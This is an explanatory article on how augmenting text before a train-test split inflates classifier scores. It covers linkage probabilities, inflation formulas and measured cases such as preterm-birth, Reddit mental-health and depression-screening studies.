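# Train-test leakage from augmenting text before the split, and how to build unaugmented held-out sets

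## What is a held-out set, and what does augmenting before the split do to it?

Train-test leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a model during training, so the model scores higher on the test than it would on new data. With text, this can happen when developers add reworded, translated or copied versions of a dataset's records before splitting it at random into training and test sets. Versions of the same original end up in both sets, and the test no longer measures how the model handles new texts.

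### What a test score estimates

A text classifier assigns labels to texts, such as "abusive" or "acceptable" to forum posts. Developers fit it to a training set of posts that people have already labelled. Its score on those same posts is weak evidence of how well it will label new ones. *Cross-validation*, a chapter of the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case of a model that merely repeats the labels of its training samples. Such a model would score perfectly on those samples and fail on anything new.

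Developers therefore keep some labelled data out of the fitting and score the model there. The quantity they are after is the generalization error, which the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a page of course notes, defines as the expected loss on a random future example. A test set gives an estimate of it:

$$E[\ell(f(x), y)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

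Here $f$ is the fitted model, $x$ a text, $y$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The sum runs over the $n$ test records. The average on the right is a sound estimate if the test records are independent draws from the texts of interest and $f$ does not depend on them. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* stresses the second condition. Estimating a fixed classifier's error is just estimating a mean, but the training error is biased because the model depends on the training sample.

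For most text tasks, a "random future example" is a new source text: an original record, with no relative in the training set.

Projects usually hold out a validation set, used for choices such as the model's settings or when to stop training, and a test set, used for the final score. The two need to be separate because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on the test set has, in effect, trained on it. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) recommends using the test set only once, at the end. When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace the fixed validation set. It splits the training data into $k$ parts, called folds, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats until each fold has been used for scoring.

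The simplest score is accuracy, the share of records that the model labels correctly. It misleads when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 posts are acceptable, a model that calls every post acceptable has an accuracy of 90%. Two other measures are common in the work on leakage:

- **Macro-F1.** Precision is the share of the model's "abusive" labels that are right, and recall is the share of abusive posts that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes with equal weight. The model above gets an F1 of about 0.95 on acceptable posts and 0 on abusive ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.
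- **AUC.** Many classifiers output a number, and a threshold turns it into a label. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random positive record gets a higher number than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Ways of augmenting text

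Augmentation means adding synthetic records to a dataset, including variants, which are records derived from a source text. A source text and all its variants form a lineage group. The examples below start from the same complaint: "The delivery came late and the box had a hole in it."

| Method | Example of a variant |
|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | The delivery came late and the carton had a hole in it. |
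| Word deletion | The delivery late and the box had hole in it. |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | The delivery arrived late and there was a hole in the box. |
| Paraphrase by a language model | My parcel turned up behind schedule, with damaged packaging. |
| Translation | La entrega llegó tarde y la caja tenía un agujero. |
| Oversampling by copying | The delivery came late and the box had a hole in it. |

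Augmentation is attractive because variants inherit the label of their source, so they need no new human labelling. In *EDA*, Wei and Zou (2019) applied four simple word-level edits (synonym replacement, random insertion, swapping and deletion) to the training sentences of five classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training sentences, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets. To check whether the edits preserved the labels, they also fed nine variants of each test sentence to a network trained without augmentation. The network's internal representations of the variants were close to those of the originals, which suggests that the labels still applied but also means that a variant is a poor substitute for a new text.

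Copying is the crudest method, and people use it mainly to give a rare class more weight. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) used it as their baseline in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labeled by emotion. The rarest emotion, grief, has 75 samples. Threefold oversampling of the five rarest emotions raised one model's macro-F1 on those classes from 0.211 to 0.330, while its macro-F1 on the other classes fell from 0.522 to 0.509.

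In the same experiments, Radliński and colleagues measured how far the more sophisticated variants drift from their sources. A sentence and its variant shared on average about half of their combined vocabulary after back-translation with DeepL, and under a fifth after paraphrasing by GPT-4. Similarity of meaning, measured as the cosine between numerical representations of the two sentences (1 for identical direction), fell much less, to about 0.87 for back-translation and 0.70 for paraphrasing. Two records can therefore be closely related without looking alike, and removing exact duplicates will leave both in the dataset.

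### SMOTE

Much of the evidence on augmenting before the split concerns SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which operates on feature vectors (lists of numbers) rather than directly on text. It creates new examples of a rare class by interpolating between existing ones. For a text, the feature vector might be word counts or the output of a language model. SMOTE dates from 2002, and Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 34,000 works that cite it in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*.

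For an example $x_i$ of the rare class, SMOTE finds its nearest neighbours within that class (five in the standard version), picks one of them, $x_j$, at random, and places a new point somewhere on the line between the two:

$$x_{new} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i), \quad \lambda \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

In *SMOTE*, a 2011 posting of the original paper, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues work through an example with $x_i = (6, 4)$ and $x_j = (4, 3)$. The difference is $(-2, -1)$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ would give the new point $(5, 3.5)$, which receives the rare label. Unlike a paraphrase, the new point is made from two original examples and carries information about both.

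### Ten posts, two pipelines

Suppose a developer has ten labelled posts, numbered 1 to 10, and makes four variants of each, lettered a to d. Four is a realistic number because Wei and Zou recommend four variants per sentence for training sets of 5,000 or more, and sixteen for sets of 500. The posts and their variants make 50 records in ten lineage groups.

In the first pipeline, the developer augments the posts and then splits the resulting records at the row level, assigning each record at random regardless of which post it came from. Forty records go to training and ten to the test set. In the second pipeline, the developer splits the ten posts first, eight for training and two for testing, and augments only the eight. The table shows one possible draw for each pipeline.

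| Post | Augment, then split: training | Augment, then split: test | Split, then augment: training | Split, then augment: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1a, 1c, 1d | 1b | 1, 1a–1d | |
| 2 | 2a, 2b, 2c | 2, 2d | 2, 2a–2d | |
| 3 | 3, 3a–3d | | | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 4b, 4c, 4d | 4a | 4, 4a–4d | |
| 5 | 5, 5a, 5b, 5d | 5c | 5, 5a–5d | |
| 6 | 6a–6d | 6 | 6, 6a–6d | |
| 7 | 7, 7b, 7d | 7a, 7c | 7, 7a–7d | |
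| 8 | 8, 8a–8d | | | 8 |
| 9 | 9, 9a, 9b, 9c | 9d | 9, 9a–9d | |
| 10 | 10, 10a, 10c, 10d | 10b | 10, 10a–10d | |
| **Records** | **40** | **10** | **40** | **2** |

In the first pipeline, all ten test records are lineage-linked, meaning that each has at least one relative in the training set. Here each has three or four, all correctly labeled. The problem affects original records as well as synthetic ones. The test record from post 6 is the untouched original, and all four of its rewrites are in the training set. This result is typical of a random split, because a test record has no relatives in the training set only if its whole group of five lands among the ten test places, which almost never happens.

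The second pipeline has no linked records. Its training set is just as large, although it draws on eight posts instead of ten. Its test set has two records instead of ten, but the first pipeline's ten test records all came from posts that were also in the training set, so none of them tested the model on a new post. A developer who finds two test posts too few needs more source texts or cross-validation over posts, because more variants of the same posts will not help.

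Inflation is the difference between the score from the first pipeline and the score the same procedure would get on new source texts. Scores on a validation set drawn by the same row-level split are inflated too, and the developer then uses them to choose settings. Cross-validation does not prevent this if the developer augments the data before dividing it into folds. With SMOTE, for example, a point interpolated from a test record can then enter the training folds.

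Lones warns, under the heading "Don't do data augmentation before splitting your data", that in the worst case most of the test set will be variants of the training samples.

### Where this fault sits among the kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. They distinguish eight types under three heads:

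- **No clean separation of training and test data:** having no test set at all, preprocessing both parts together, selecting features on both parts together, and duplicates across the split.
- **Illegitimate features:** inputs that would not be available at prediction time or that stand in for the answer. This head is a single type.
- **A test set that does not represent the population of interest:** training on data from after the test period, dependence between training and test samples, and biased sampling of the test set.

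Augmenting before the split falls under the first category. Kapoor and Narayanan use oversampling before the split as an example of preprocessing the training and test sets together. Exact copies also count as duplicates. Paraphrases and translations also resemble the dependence type. The standard example of that type is a study with observations of the same patient in both sets.

In their account, dependence between training and test samples is not leakage if the claim is about a population with the same dependence. For example, a developer whose spam filter only has to catch rewordings of known spam could fairly test it on rewordings of the training messages, but that test would not be evidence that the filter catches new spam.

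Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, classifies leakage by mechanism instead. Estimation leakage comes from computing something like an average over all the data before the split. Selection leakage comes from choosing a model by its held-out results. Boundary leakage comes from a random split that ignores structure such as time or groups. Copies or near-copies of test rows in the training set fall under memorization, which produced the largest raw effects in Roth's experiments. Estimation leakage hardly changed AUC. The experiments used only tabular data (rows and columns), and Roth leaves open whether the results extend to text.

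### How widespread it is

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected studies across 22 papers documenting errors in 17 scientific fields. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Their living survey, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that even that total is a vast underestimate.

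Both counts cover all kinds of leakage, not just leakage from augmentation. Of the 648 papers, 156 come from a single review in law, which reported illegitimate features, temporal leakage and dependence between training and test data. Ten of the survey's 41 reviews report papers that preprocessed the two sets together, but that category also includes filling in missing values.

Intharah and colleagues directly estimated how often researchers apply SMOTE and similar resampling before splitting their data. They drew a random sample of applied papers and obtained the full text of 110 applications. In 46 of these, the researchers had resampled the whole dataset before the split. In 41 they stated that they had resampled only the training data, and the other 23 papers did not say. Weighted by period of publication, an estimated 37.0% of applications resampled before splitting (95% interval 25.6%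 to 48.4%). The error appeared in 11 of the 29 papers published by the end of 2020, 22 of the 42 published from 2021 to 2023, and 13 of the 39 published later. Intharah and colleagues interpret these figures as showing no trend. Most applications in the wider sample used tabular data, and only 24 of 289 used social or text data, so the rate could be quite different among people who paraphrase or translate their training texts.

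## Why do scores rise when variants of one text fall on both sides of the split?

How much a row-level split inflates scores depends on what share of test records have another variant of the same text in the training set, and on how much those variants help the model. The share can be calculated with simple probability. The benefit to the model has to be measured by experiment, because it depends on the model, the labels and how similar the variants are.

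### The chance of a relative in training

Take a test record whose lineage group has $g$ members, and suppose the split sends each record to the training set with probability $p$. The test record has $g-1$ relatives. Each of them misses the training set with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^{g-1}$. The chance that the test record is lineage-linked is therefore

$$P(\text{linked}) \approx 1-(1-p)^{g-1}$$

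| Training share $p$ | $g=2$ (one variant per text) | $g=3$ | $g=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 93.8% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

If each text has one paraphrase, a random 80/20 split leaves about four in five test records with their other version in the training set. With tenfold cross-validation, which trains on 90% of the data each time, the share rises to about nine in ten.

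The formula is approximate because a real split fixes the sizes of the training and test sets, so records are not assigned independently. The difference is small. For the ten posts with four variants each, the exact chance is 99.94%, while the formula gives 99.84%.

When group sizes vary, the linked share is the average of this chance over test records. Large groups count for more in that average because they supply more of the records. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) split a Reddit corpus 80/10/10 in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*. In a class whose groups averaged 3.7 members, 94.7% of test records were linked. The formula gives 98.7% for $g=3.7$, but a somewhat lower share would be expected if some posts had few variants or none.

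### From linked records to the reported score

Let $q$ be the linked share of the test set. The reported accuracy is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{reported}} = q\,A_{\text{linked}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose each text has two variants, so that $q = 0.96$, and the model labels 95% of linked records correctly but only 70% of new ones. Its test accuracy is then $0.96 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.70 = 0.94$. If the model would also get 70% on new source texts, the test score is 24 points too high.

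The test set contains too few new records to give a reliable estimate. A test set of 1,000 would contain about 40, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 40 records has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. With four variants per text, it would contain one or two.

The example also assumes that linked and new records are equally hard. That is roughly true if every source text has the same number of variants, because then only chance decides which records end up without a relative. It can be badly wrong otherwise. A more general expression compares the linked records with themselves:

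$$\text{inflation} \approx q\,(A_{\text{linked}} - A^{*}_{\text{linked}})$$

Here $A^{*}_{\text{linked}}$ is the accuracy the model would have on the same records if their relatives were not in the training set. The expression treats accuracy on the other records as unchanged.

### A check on purchase records

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) tests classifiers that assign a commodity code to a purchase line such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". The main dataset has 343,484 usable lines from California state purchase orders and 13,399 codes. It contains no augmented text, but lines repeat because agencies buy the same items again, and a random split puts some of the repeats in training and some in the test set.

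Gupta fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters, on such a split. The model was right on 54.0% of the test lines whose text also appeared in training and on 29.6% of the novel ones. Lines with seen text made up 58.2% of the test set, so the weighted average is $0.582 \times 54.0 + 0.418 \times 29.6 = 43.8$, which is the overall accuracy Gupta reports.

Gupta then split the data by group, keeping all lines with the same text on one side. Every test line was now novel, but accuracy fell only to 40.4%, not to 29.6%. The inflation was 3.4 points, much smaller than the earlier 24.4-point gap between seen and novel lines.

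Much of the explanation is probably which lines count as novel under a random split. An item bought once is always novel if it lands in the test set, while an item bought five times almost never is, according to the linkage formula. The novel lines are therefore mostly one-off purchases, which seem harder to classify whether or not the model has seen them. The grouped test set contains both unseen one-off items and unseen items that agencies buy often.

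As a rough estimate, if the one-off lines scored 29.6% under both splits, the frequently bought ones must have scored about 48% in the grouped test, where they had no copies in training. Having a copy in training would then have raised their accuracy by about 6 points, to 54%. The other 18 or 19 points of the gap between the two groups would remain without any copies.

Gupta gives two other reasons. The first is that grouping identical texts still leaves near-duplicates and shared brand names across the split, which help the model on "unseen" items. This is right, so 40.4% may itself be too high for items unlike anything in the training data. Gupta's other suggestion, that the grouped training set is more varied, seems doubtful. A random split scatters an item's copies, so each item is more likely to have at least one copy in training, and the random training set should contain more different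 items.

The right number depends on what the model is for. In a commercial product that Gupta built, the classifier receives only lines that can't be resolved from earlier records, so they closely resemble the novel lines of the random split. Reviewers accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions unchanged. On the California data, the strongest simple classifier had scored 31.9% on novel lines and 45.9% overall. Gupta treats the match between 32.4% and 31.9% only as corroboration, because the product covers different organisations with different codes and the reviews come from a single month.

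Exact repeats in purchase records are easier to recognise than paraphrases in augmented text, but a remembered answer can be wrong because the same purchase text can carry different codes. In the California data, 47.6% of lines have a text that appears under more than one code. An augmented variant, however, inherits its source's label, so a model that recognises the source and remembers its label will always be marked correct.

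### Which models gain most

How much a variant of a test text in the training set raises the score depends on the model. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test text the label of the most similar training text. If that training text is a variant of the test text, the two share a label and the prediction is correct, however odd or ambiguous the test text is. Naive Bayes keeps only summary statistics for each class, such as how often each word occurs, and one variant among thousands of training texts barely changes them.

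Roth measured the difference on tabular data by copying rows from the evaluation folds into the training data. The experiment covered up to 2,047 datasets, depending on the algorithm. The effect size in the table is the mean rise in AUC across datasets, divided by the standard deviation of that rise.

| Model | 5% duplication | 10% duplication | 30% duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
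| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Roth attributes the order to how closely each model can fit individual training examples, which is different from how well it predicts. An unrestricted decision tree keeps dividing the data until it fits every row. A random forest averages many trees grown on different resamples, which reduces the effect of any one row. XGBoost also combines trees but limits their depth by default, and it gained less than a single tree although it usually predicts better.

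At 10% duplication, AUC rose by about 0.013 to 0.026 for the high-capacity models. An effect size near 1 mostly means that the rise was consistent across datasets, not that it was large.

Roth also reports effects of about 0.55 for SMOTE and for random oversampling. The paper's introduction explains that these synthetic rows replicate training rows and do not cross the split, so they are not measurements of the leak discussed here. (A later passage describes the SMOTE step as "before splitting", which adds to the confusion.)

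Scores also rose in a smaller benchmark, but the order of the models by size of gain was different. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) appended exact copies of 20% of the test rows to the training set, for eight tabular datasets and three models. AUC rose by 1.52 points on average (95% interval 0.40 to 2.80), with gains of 2.55 for random forests, 1.35 for nearest neighbours and 0.65 for logistic regression. Sharma's nearest-neighbour model takes a vote among five neighbours, and a single copy of a test record supplies only one vote. Four variants of the record in the training set could supply four of the five.

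Sharma's results also depended on how much room there was to improve. The rise was 4.82 points on a synthetic dataset where the clean AUC was 0.735, and 0.04 points on a wine dataset where it was already 0.997. A small rise on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of how much the same mistake would inflate scores on a hard one. Computing the scaling or the fill-in values for missing data on the whole dataset before the split had almost no effect on average, but those steps did not put any test record or its label into the training set.

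Gupta's results do not support the idea that leakage inflates scores more for bigger models. The table shows percent accuracy at the finest level of codes, on the California data and on purchases that Washington State agencies made through Amazon. The inflation figures come from unrounded scores.

| Model | California: random | grouped | inflation | Washington: random | grouped | inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
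| 1-nearest neighbour | 43.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 8.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 45.9 | 40.8 | 5.1 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 2.5 |
| DistilBERT | 43.8 | 40.4 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 4.1 |
| Nearest class average | 23.3 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 |
| Most common code | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 | 4.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |

Naive Bayes lost more than DistilBERT on the California data, even though DistilBERT is by far the largest of these models. This is probably because more than half of the California codes have fewer than five lines, so one repeated line can be a large part of the data naive Bayes has for a code. The Washington data have about five times as many lines per code, and there naive Bayes lost the least of the four models that read the text. DistilBERT trained for only three passes over the California data. Its macro-F1 was 5.1%, against 14.7% for the nearest-neighbour model, so it had hardly learned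 the rare codes, let alone memorised single lines. Gupta's experiment therefore does not settle whether neural networks trained without restraints against overfitting gain at least as much as random forests, as Roth expects.

The uneven gains can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On the Washington data, the nearest-neighbour lookup scores 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1% under the random split, but DistilBERT leads by 3.6 points under the grouped split. Subtracting a standard correction from the leaky scores would not fix this, because leakage inflates the two models' scores by different amounts.

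Roth and Sharma both copied only a minority of the test rows, whereas augmenting before the split links nearly all of them to training rows. In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) simulated copying from 0% to 100% of the test samples into training and found inflated accuracy even at low levels. But all of these experiments used exact copies. How much a paraphrase helps depends on whether the model represents it as close to its source. A model that compares words will fail to match many paraphrases to their sources, but a pretrained language model may well match them.

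### Other routes into the training set

Information about a test text reaches the model most directly through a variant of that text in the training set. Augmentation also creates several less direct routes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Route | What happens | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Variants on both sides | Training data contain a relative of the test record | Yes, for text and tables |
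| Interpolation | A training point is partly made from a test record | Yes, mostly for numerical data |
| Generator fitted on all data | The generator learns from test texts, then produces training texts | No measured inflation |
| Test texts in a prompt | A language model imitates test texts when writing training texts | None known |
| Augmenting only some classes | Traces of the augmentation give away the label | Indirect |

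A 2019 review of brain-scan classifiers, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, listed "late split" as a cause of leakage. The term covered both augmenting images before setting the test data aside and pre-training an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input) on data that included the test set.

SMOTE interpolates between records, so running it before the split can put part of a test record's features, along with its label, into the training set. MixUp, which blends pairs of records and their labels, can do the same.

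There is good evidence that resampling before the split inflates scores when it creates new records out of old ones. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (2015) compared resampling before and within cross-validation on a range of datasets. On a small lung dataset, resampling before cross-validation inflated AUC by up to 0.14 with oversampling and 0.23 with SMOTE. The bias grew with the number of synthetic samples and was very small for very large datasets. Undersampling, which only removes records, produced no bias even when done before cross-validation. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested the same faulty order of steps on a dataset of telephone customers. SMOTE inflated the score, but giving the rare class more weight in training did not.

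The size of the rise also depends on the metric. In *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*, a study of network attacks, resampling before the split raised accuracy by 7.4 to 9.1 percentage points and macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.17. The synthetic records belonged mainly to rare attack types, which count for more in macro-F1 than in accuracy. The study used SMOTE-ENN, which creates synthetic records by interpolation and then removes records whose neighbours have other labels. Doing this before the split would also remove difficult records from the test set, so interpolation may not explain the whole rise.

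A developer might fine-tune a language model on every available post, then add the posts it generates only to the training set. No test post has a direct variant there, but the generator may have memorised parts of the test posts and reproduced them. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) discusses a related risk in its own experiments, which fitted several generators on all the real data, then trained models on one synthetic dataset and tested them on another. The paper acknowledges that this might make errors look too small, but reports no sign of it when using the generators as an ensemble. That result does not rule out the problem for a single overfitted generator.

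Medical researchers already guard against this leakage. *Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes a "split-before-generate" protocol, in which the image generator sees only training data. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends the same order. Neither paper measures how much generating before the split would have changed the scores.

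**Test texts in a generation prompt.** Leakage can also occur without fine-tuning the language model, when a developer pastes a few posts into a prompt and asks for more like them. If one of those posts later goes to the test set, its imitations are in effect variants of it, and a row-level record of the data may not show where they came from. No published experiment seems to isolate this form of leakage. Developers can at least look for close copies. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) removed duplicates across its split and then confirmed that no synthetic training document had a cosine similarity of 0.88 or more to any real test document. Such a check would miss looser imitations.

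Developers often augment only the rare classes. Suppose they have a language model paraphrase the abusive posts but not the acceptable ones. The paraphrases will be tidier than ordinary forum posts, so a classifier can learn that tidy posts are abusive. This rule works very well on a test set drawn from the same augmented data, but it is useless or harmful on real posts. Word deletion can create the same problem, since a sentence with a missing word is more likely to come from an augmented class.

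Unlike the other routes, this one does not require a link between a test record and a training record, so a group split will not remove it as long as the test set contains augmented texts. Lones therefore lists it as a separate problem, in which the model overfits the character of the augmented data and this overfitting cannot be detected with an augmented test set.

The closest measurements come from datasets whose classes had different origins. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that typography, archive details and author biographies could reveal which class a text belonged to. In a set of captions, a simple classifier's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once both classes were presented the same way. In a set built around the fiction magazine *Wigleaf*, a similar fix lowered the score for predicting a text's origin from 0.90 to 0.500, the level of chance.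 Augmentation caused neither result, but paraphrasing only one class also gives the classes different origins.

Generated text can make the label more obvious. The patent study put the target labels into its prompts and checked whether classifiers relied on the label names. Masking those names and retraining lowered micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all labels, from 0.702 to 0.654. Training on the real patents alone had given 0.120, so the names accounted for only a small part of the gain.

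## How large is the inflation in measured cases?

Measured inflation ranges from less than one percentage point to almost fifty. The largest figures come from small medical datasets where researchers applied SMOTE before the split. Only a few measurements involve text, and there seems to be no controlled measurement for paraphrases or back-translation.

### Preterm birth

A public database released in 2008 holds recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, only 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Many research groups trained classifiers to predict preterm birth from these recordings, and several reported near-perfect results, although the problem is far from solved in practice.

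Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, examined 24 machine-learning studies of this database. Eleven appeared to have oversampled the preterm recordings before splitting the data. Eight others used only a subset of the recordings without justifying the choice, and two cut recordings into segments, so segments from the same recording could end up on both sides of the split. The remaining three had a sound evaluation.

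To show the effect of oversampling before the split, Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 records of five random numbers each and labelled a random 10% of them positive. The numbers had no relationship to the labels, and the AUC was 0.49 without SMOTE and 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split. It rose to 0.95 when SMOTE was applied before the split. If SMOTE balanced the classes, as it usually does, eight of every nine positive test records were synthetic points lying between real positives, and most of those real positives were in the training set. A classifier could therefore score well by learning where the synthetic points lay.

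Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt the eleven suspect studies, choosing whatever gave the best result where a paper left out a detail. They came close to the published scores when they oversampled before the split, but got much lower scores when they oversampled after it. One study had published an AUC of 0.994, and the rebuilt version reached 0.993 with the leak and 0.624 without it. For the six studies that had reported AUC on all the recordings, the leaky versions scored 0.96 to 0.99 and the corrected ones 0.47 to 0.62, a fall of 36 to 49 points. Even after trying 19 oversampling algorithms and tuning their settings, they got none of the eleven corrected versions above 0.65.

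Four of the studies reported accuracy instead, between 83% and 97%. A model that always predicts a full-term birth would be right on 87% of the real recordings, but on only about half of a test set balanced by oversampling. Oversampling before the split therefore changes what the score means, in addition to leaking information.

A reviewer of the paper said that the errors were quite obvious. Vandewiele and colleagues replied that the errors were worth documenting for that reason, since so many of the studies had passed peer review.

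### Long Reddit posts

*Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* (Hammad and Rababah, 2026) provides the most informative measurement on text. Hammad and Rababah trained classifiers to identify which of six mental-health forums a Reddit post came from, using only posts of at least 500 words. Researchers often cut such long posts into chunks. One version in the paper used 256-word windows, each overlapping the next by 64 words, which gave about two chunks per post.

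The leaky procedure has three steps:

1. Cut all the posts into chunks.
2. Copy chunks from the smaller classes at random until every class is as large as the biggest.
3. Split the chunks at random into training and test sets.

In the corrected procedure, Hammad and Rababah split the posts 80/20 before cutting them into chunks. They copied chunks only in the training set, and averaged the predictions for a post's chunks to get one prediction per post. The table shows macro-F1 for the three models they ran with both procedures. The linear support vector machine (SVM), like logistic regression, classifies a text by a weighted sum of its word features.

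| Model | Chunk and copy, then split | Split by post first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 | 29.0 |
| Linear SVM | 0.834 | 0.633 | 20.1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 | 2.8 |

Removing the leak changed the ranking of the models. The SVM was 15 points ahead of logistic regression with the leak and 2.5 points behind it without. XGBoost stayed first, but its lead over logistic regression shrank from 27 points to about one. Hammad and Rababah write that the leaky procedure gave nearly perfect scores for all models, which is not true of logistic regression.

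This leak came from chunks and exact copies, not from paraphrases. Chunks of the same post share an author and a subject, and neighbouring chunks share some wording, but the exact copies probably inflated the scores more. In a five-class version of the task, the test set has 2,909 posts about borderline personality disorder and 67 about schizophrenia. Balancing those classes by copying would turn each schizophrenia chunk into about 43 records, so practically every schizophrenia record in a leaky test set would have an exact copy in training.

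Some of the difference may arise because copying before the split also fills the test set with records from rare classes, which raises F1 on those classes even if the model is no better. Suppose a model finds 60% of the schizophrenia posts and wrongly gives that label to 1% of the others. Its F1 for schizophrenia is 0.50 on the original five-class test set, where most of the posts it labels as schizophrenia belong to other classes. On a test set with five equal classes, its F1 would be 0.73. However, the change in class balance affected all three models, and logistic regression gained only 2.8 points in total, so memorised records probably explain most of XGBoost's 29-point gain.

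The paper labels both sets of scores as post-level but does not explain how the leaky procedure produced one prediction for a post whose chunks were on both sides of the split. It also does not specify which text-selection method produced the corrected scores.

The leak also made chunking look better than it was. In the corrected five-class experiments, using fixed-size chunks instead of whole posts lowered XGBoost's score from 0.762 to 0.735 and the SVM's from 0.745 to 0.693, but raised logistic regression's from 0.636 to 0.722.

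### Depression screening

Test records can leak into training even when the test set contains no synthetic records. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) showed this in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, using recorded interviews of 180 people, 56 of whom met a questionnaire threshold for depression. Each person had one record of numbers summarising the transcript, face and voice. Some models used only the transcript and face data.

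They enlarged the training data with a form of MixUp. Each synthetic record was a blend of one depressed and one non-depressed participant:

$$x_{new} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

Each blend received the label of the parent that contributed more. In the clean version, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti set aside the test and validation participants first and made 250 blends from the rest. In the leaky version, they kept the same split of 144 development and 36 test participants but drew the parents of 250 candidate blends from all 180 people. They kept a blend for training if its first parent was a development participant, so its second parent could be a test participant.

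Over five random splits, the four model configurations had an average macro-F1 of 0.47 to 0.52 without the leak and 0.79 to 0.82 with it, and each rose by between 27.0 and 32.9 points. Their ranking also changed, although the differences between them were small compared with the variation across splits. The model that averaged separate predictions from transcript, face and voice ranked last with the leak and second without it.

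Hamza-Cherif and Settouti drew $\lambda$ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so in about half of the blends one parent supplies more than 90% of the mixture. Such a blend is almost a copy of that person, with the correct label, which helps explain why blends could have such a large effect.

By a rough calculation, this leakage could account for most of the reported increase in macro-F1. About 200 of the 250 candidates would survive, and about 40 of those would have a test participant as second parent. The test participant would contribute more than half of about 20 of these blends and therefore determine their labels. Those 20 blends would cover about 15 of the 36 test participants. If a model labelled all 15 correctly and did no better on the others, its macro-F1 would rise from about 0.51 to about 0.74.

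The two versions differed in other ways. The leaky one had fewer blends because Hamza-Cherif and Settouti discarded some candidates without replacing them. They also drew its validation set after blending, so leaked records could influence the decision threshold and when training stopped. They therefore describe the 27 to 33 points as the net effect of the whole faulty procedure.

### Migraine subtypes

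Journals were still publishing leaky results in 2024 and 2025. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) re-examined two studies of the same 400 patients across seven migraine subtypes. Both had applied SMOTE before the split, and they reported accuracies of 88% to 99.7%.

Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo rebuilt all the classifiers from both studies and tested them with fivefold cross-validation. Without augmentation, the best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.803, and the average was 0.731. The earlier 99.7% is accuracy, not macro-F1, so the gap between it and 0.803 does not measure inflation. On these data, a model that always predicts the most common subtype gets 62% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.11. Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo warn against comparing the two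 metrics directly, and they did not report macro-F1 for the leaky procedure.

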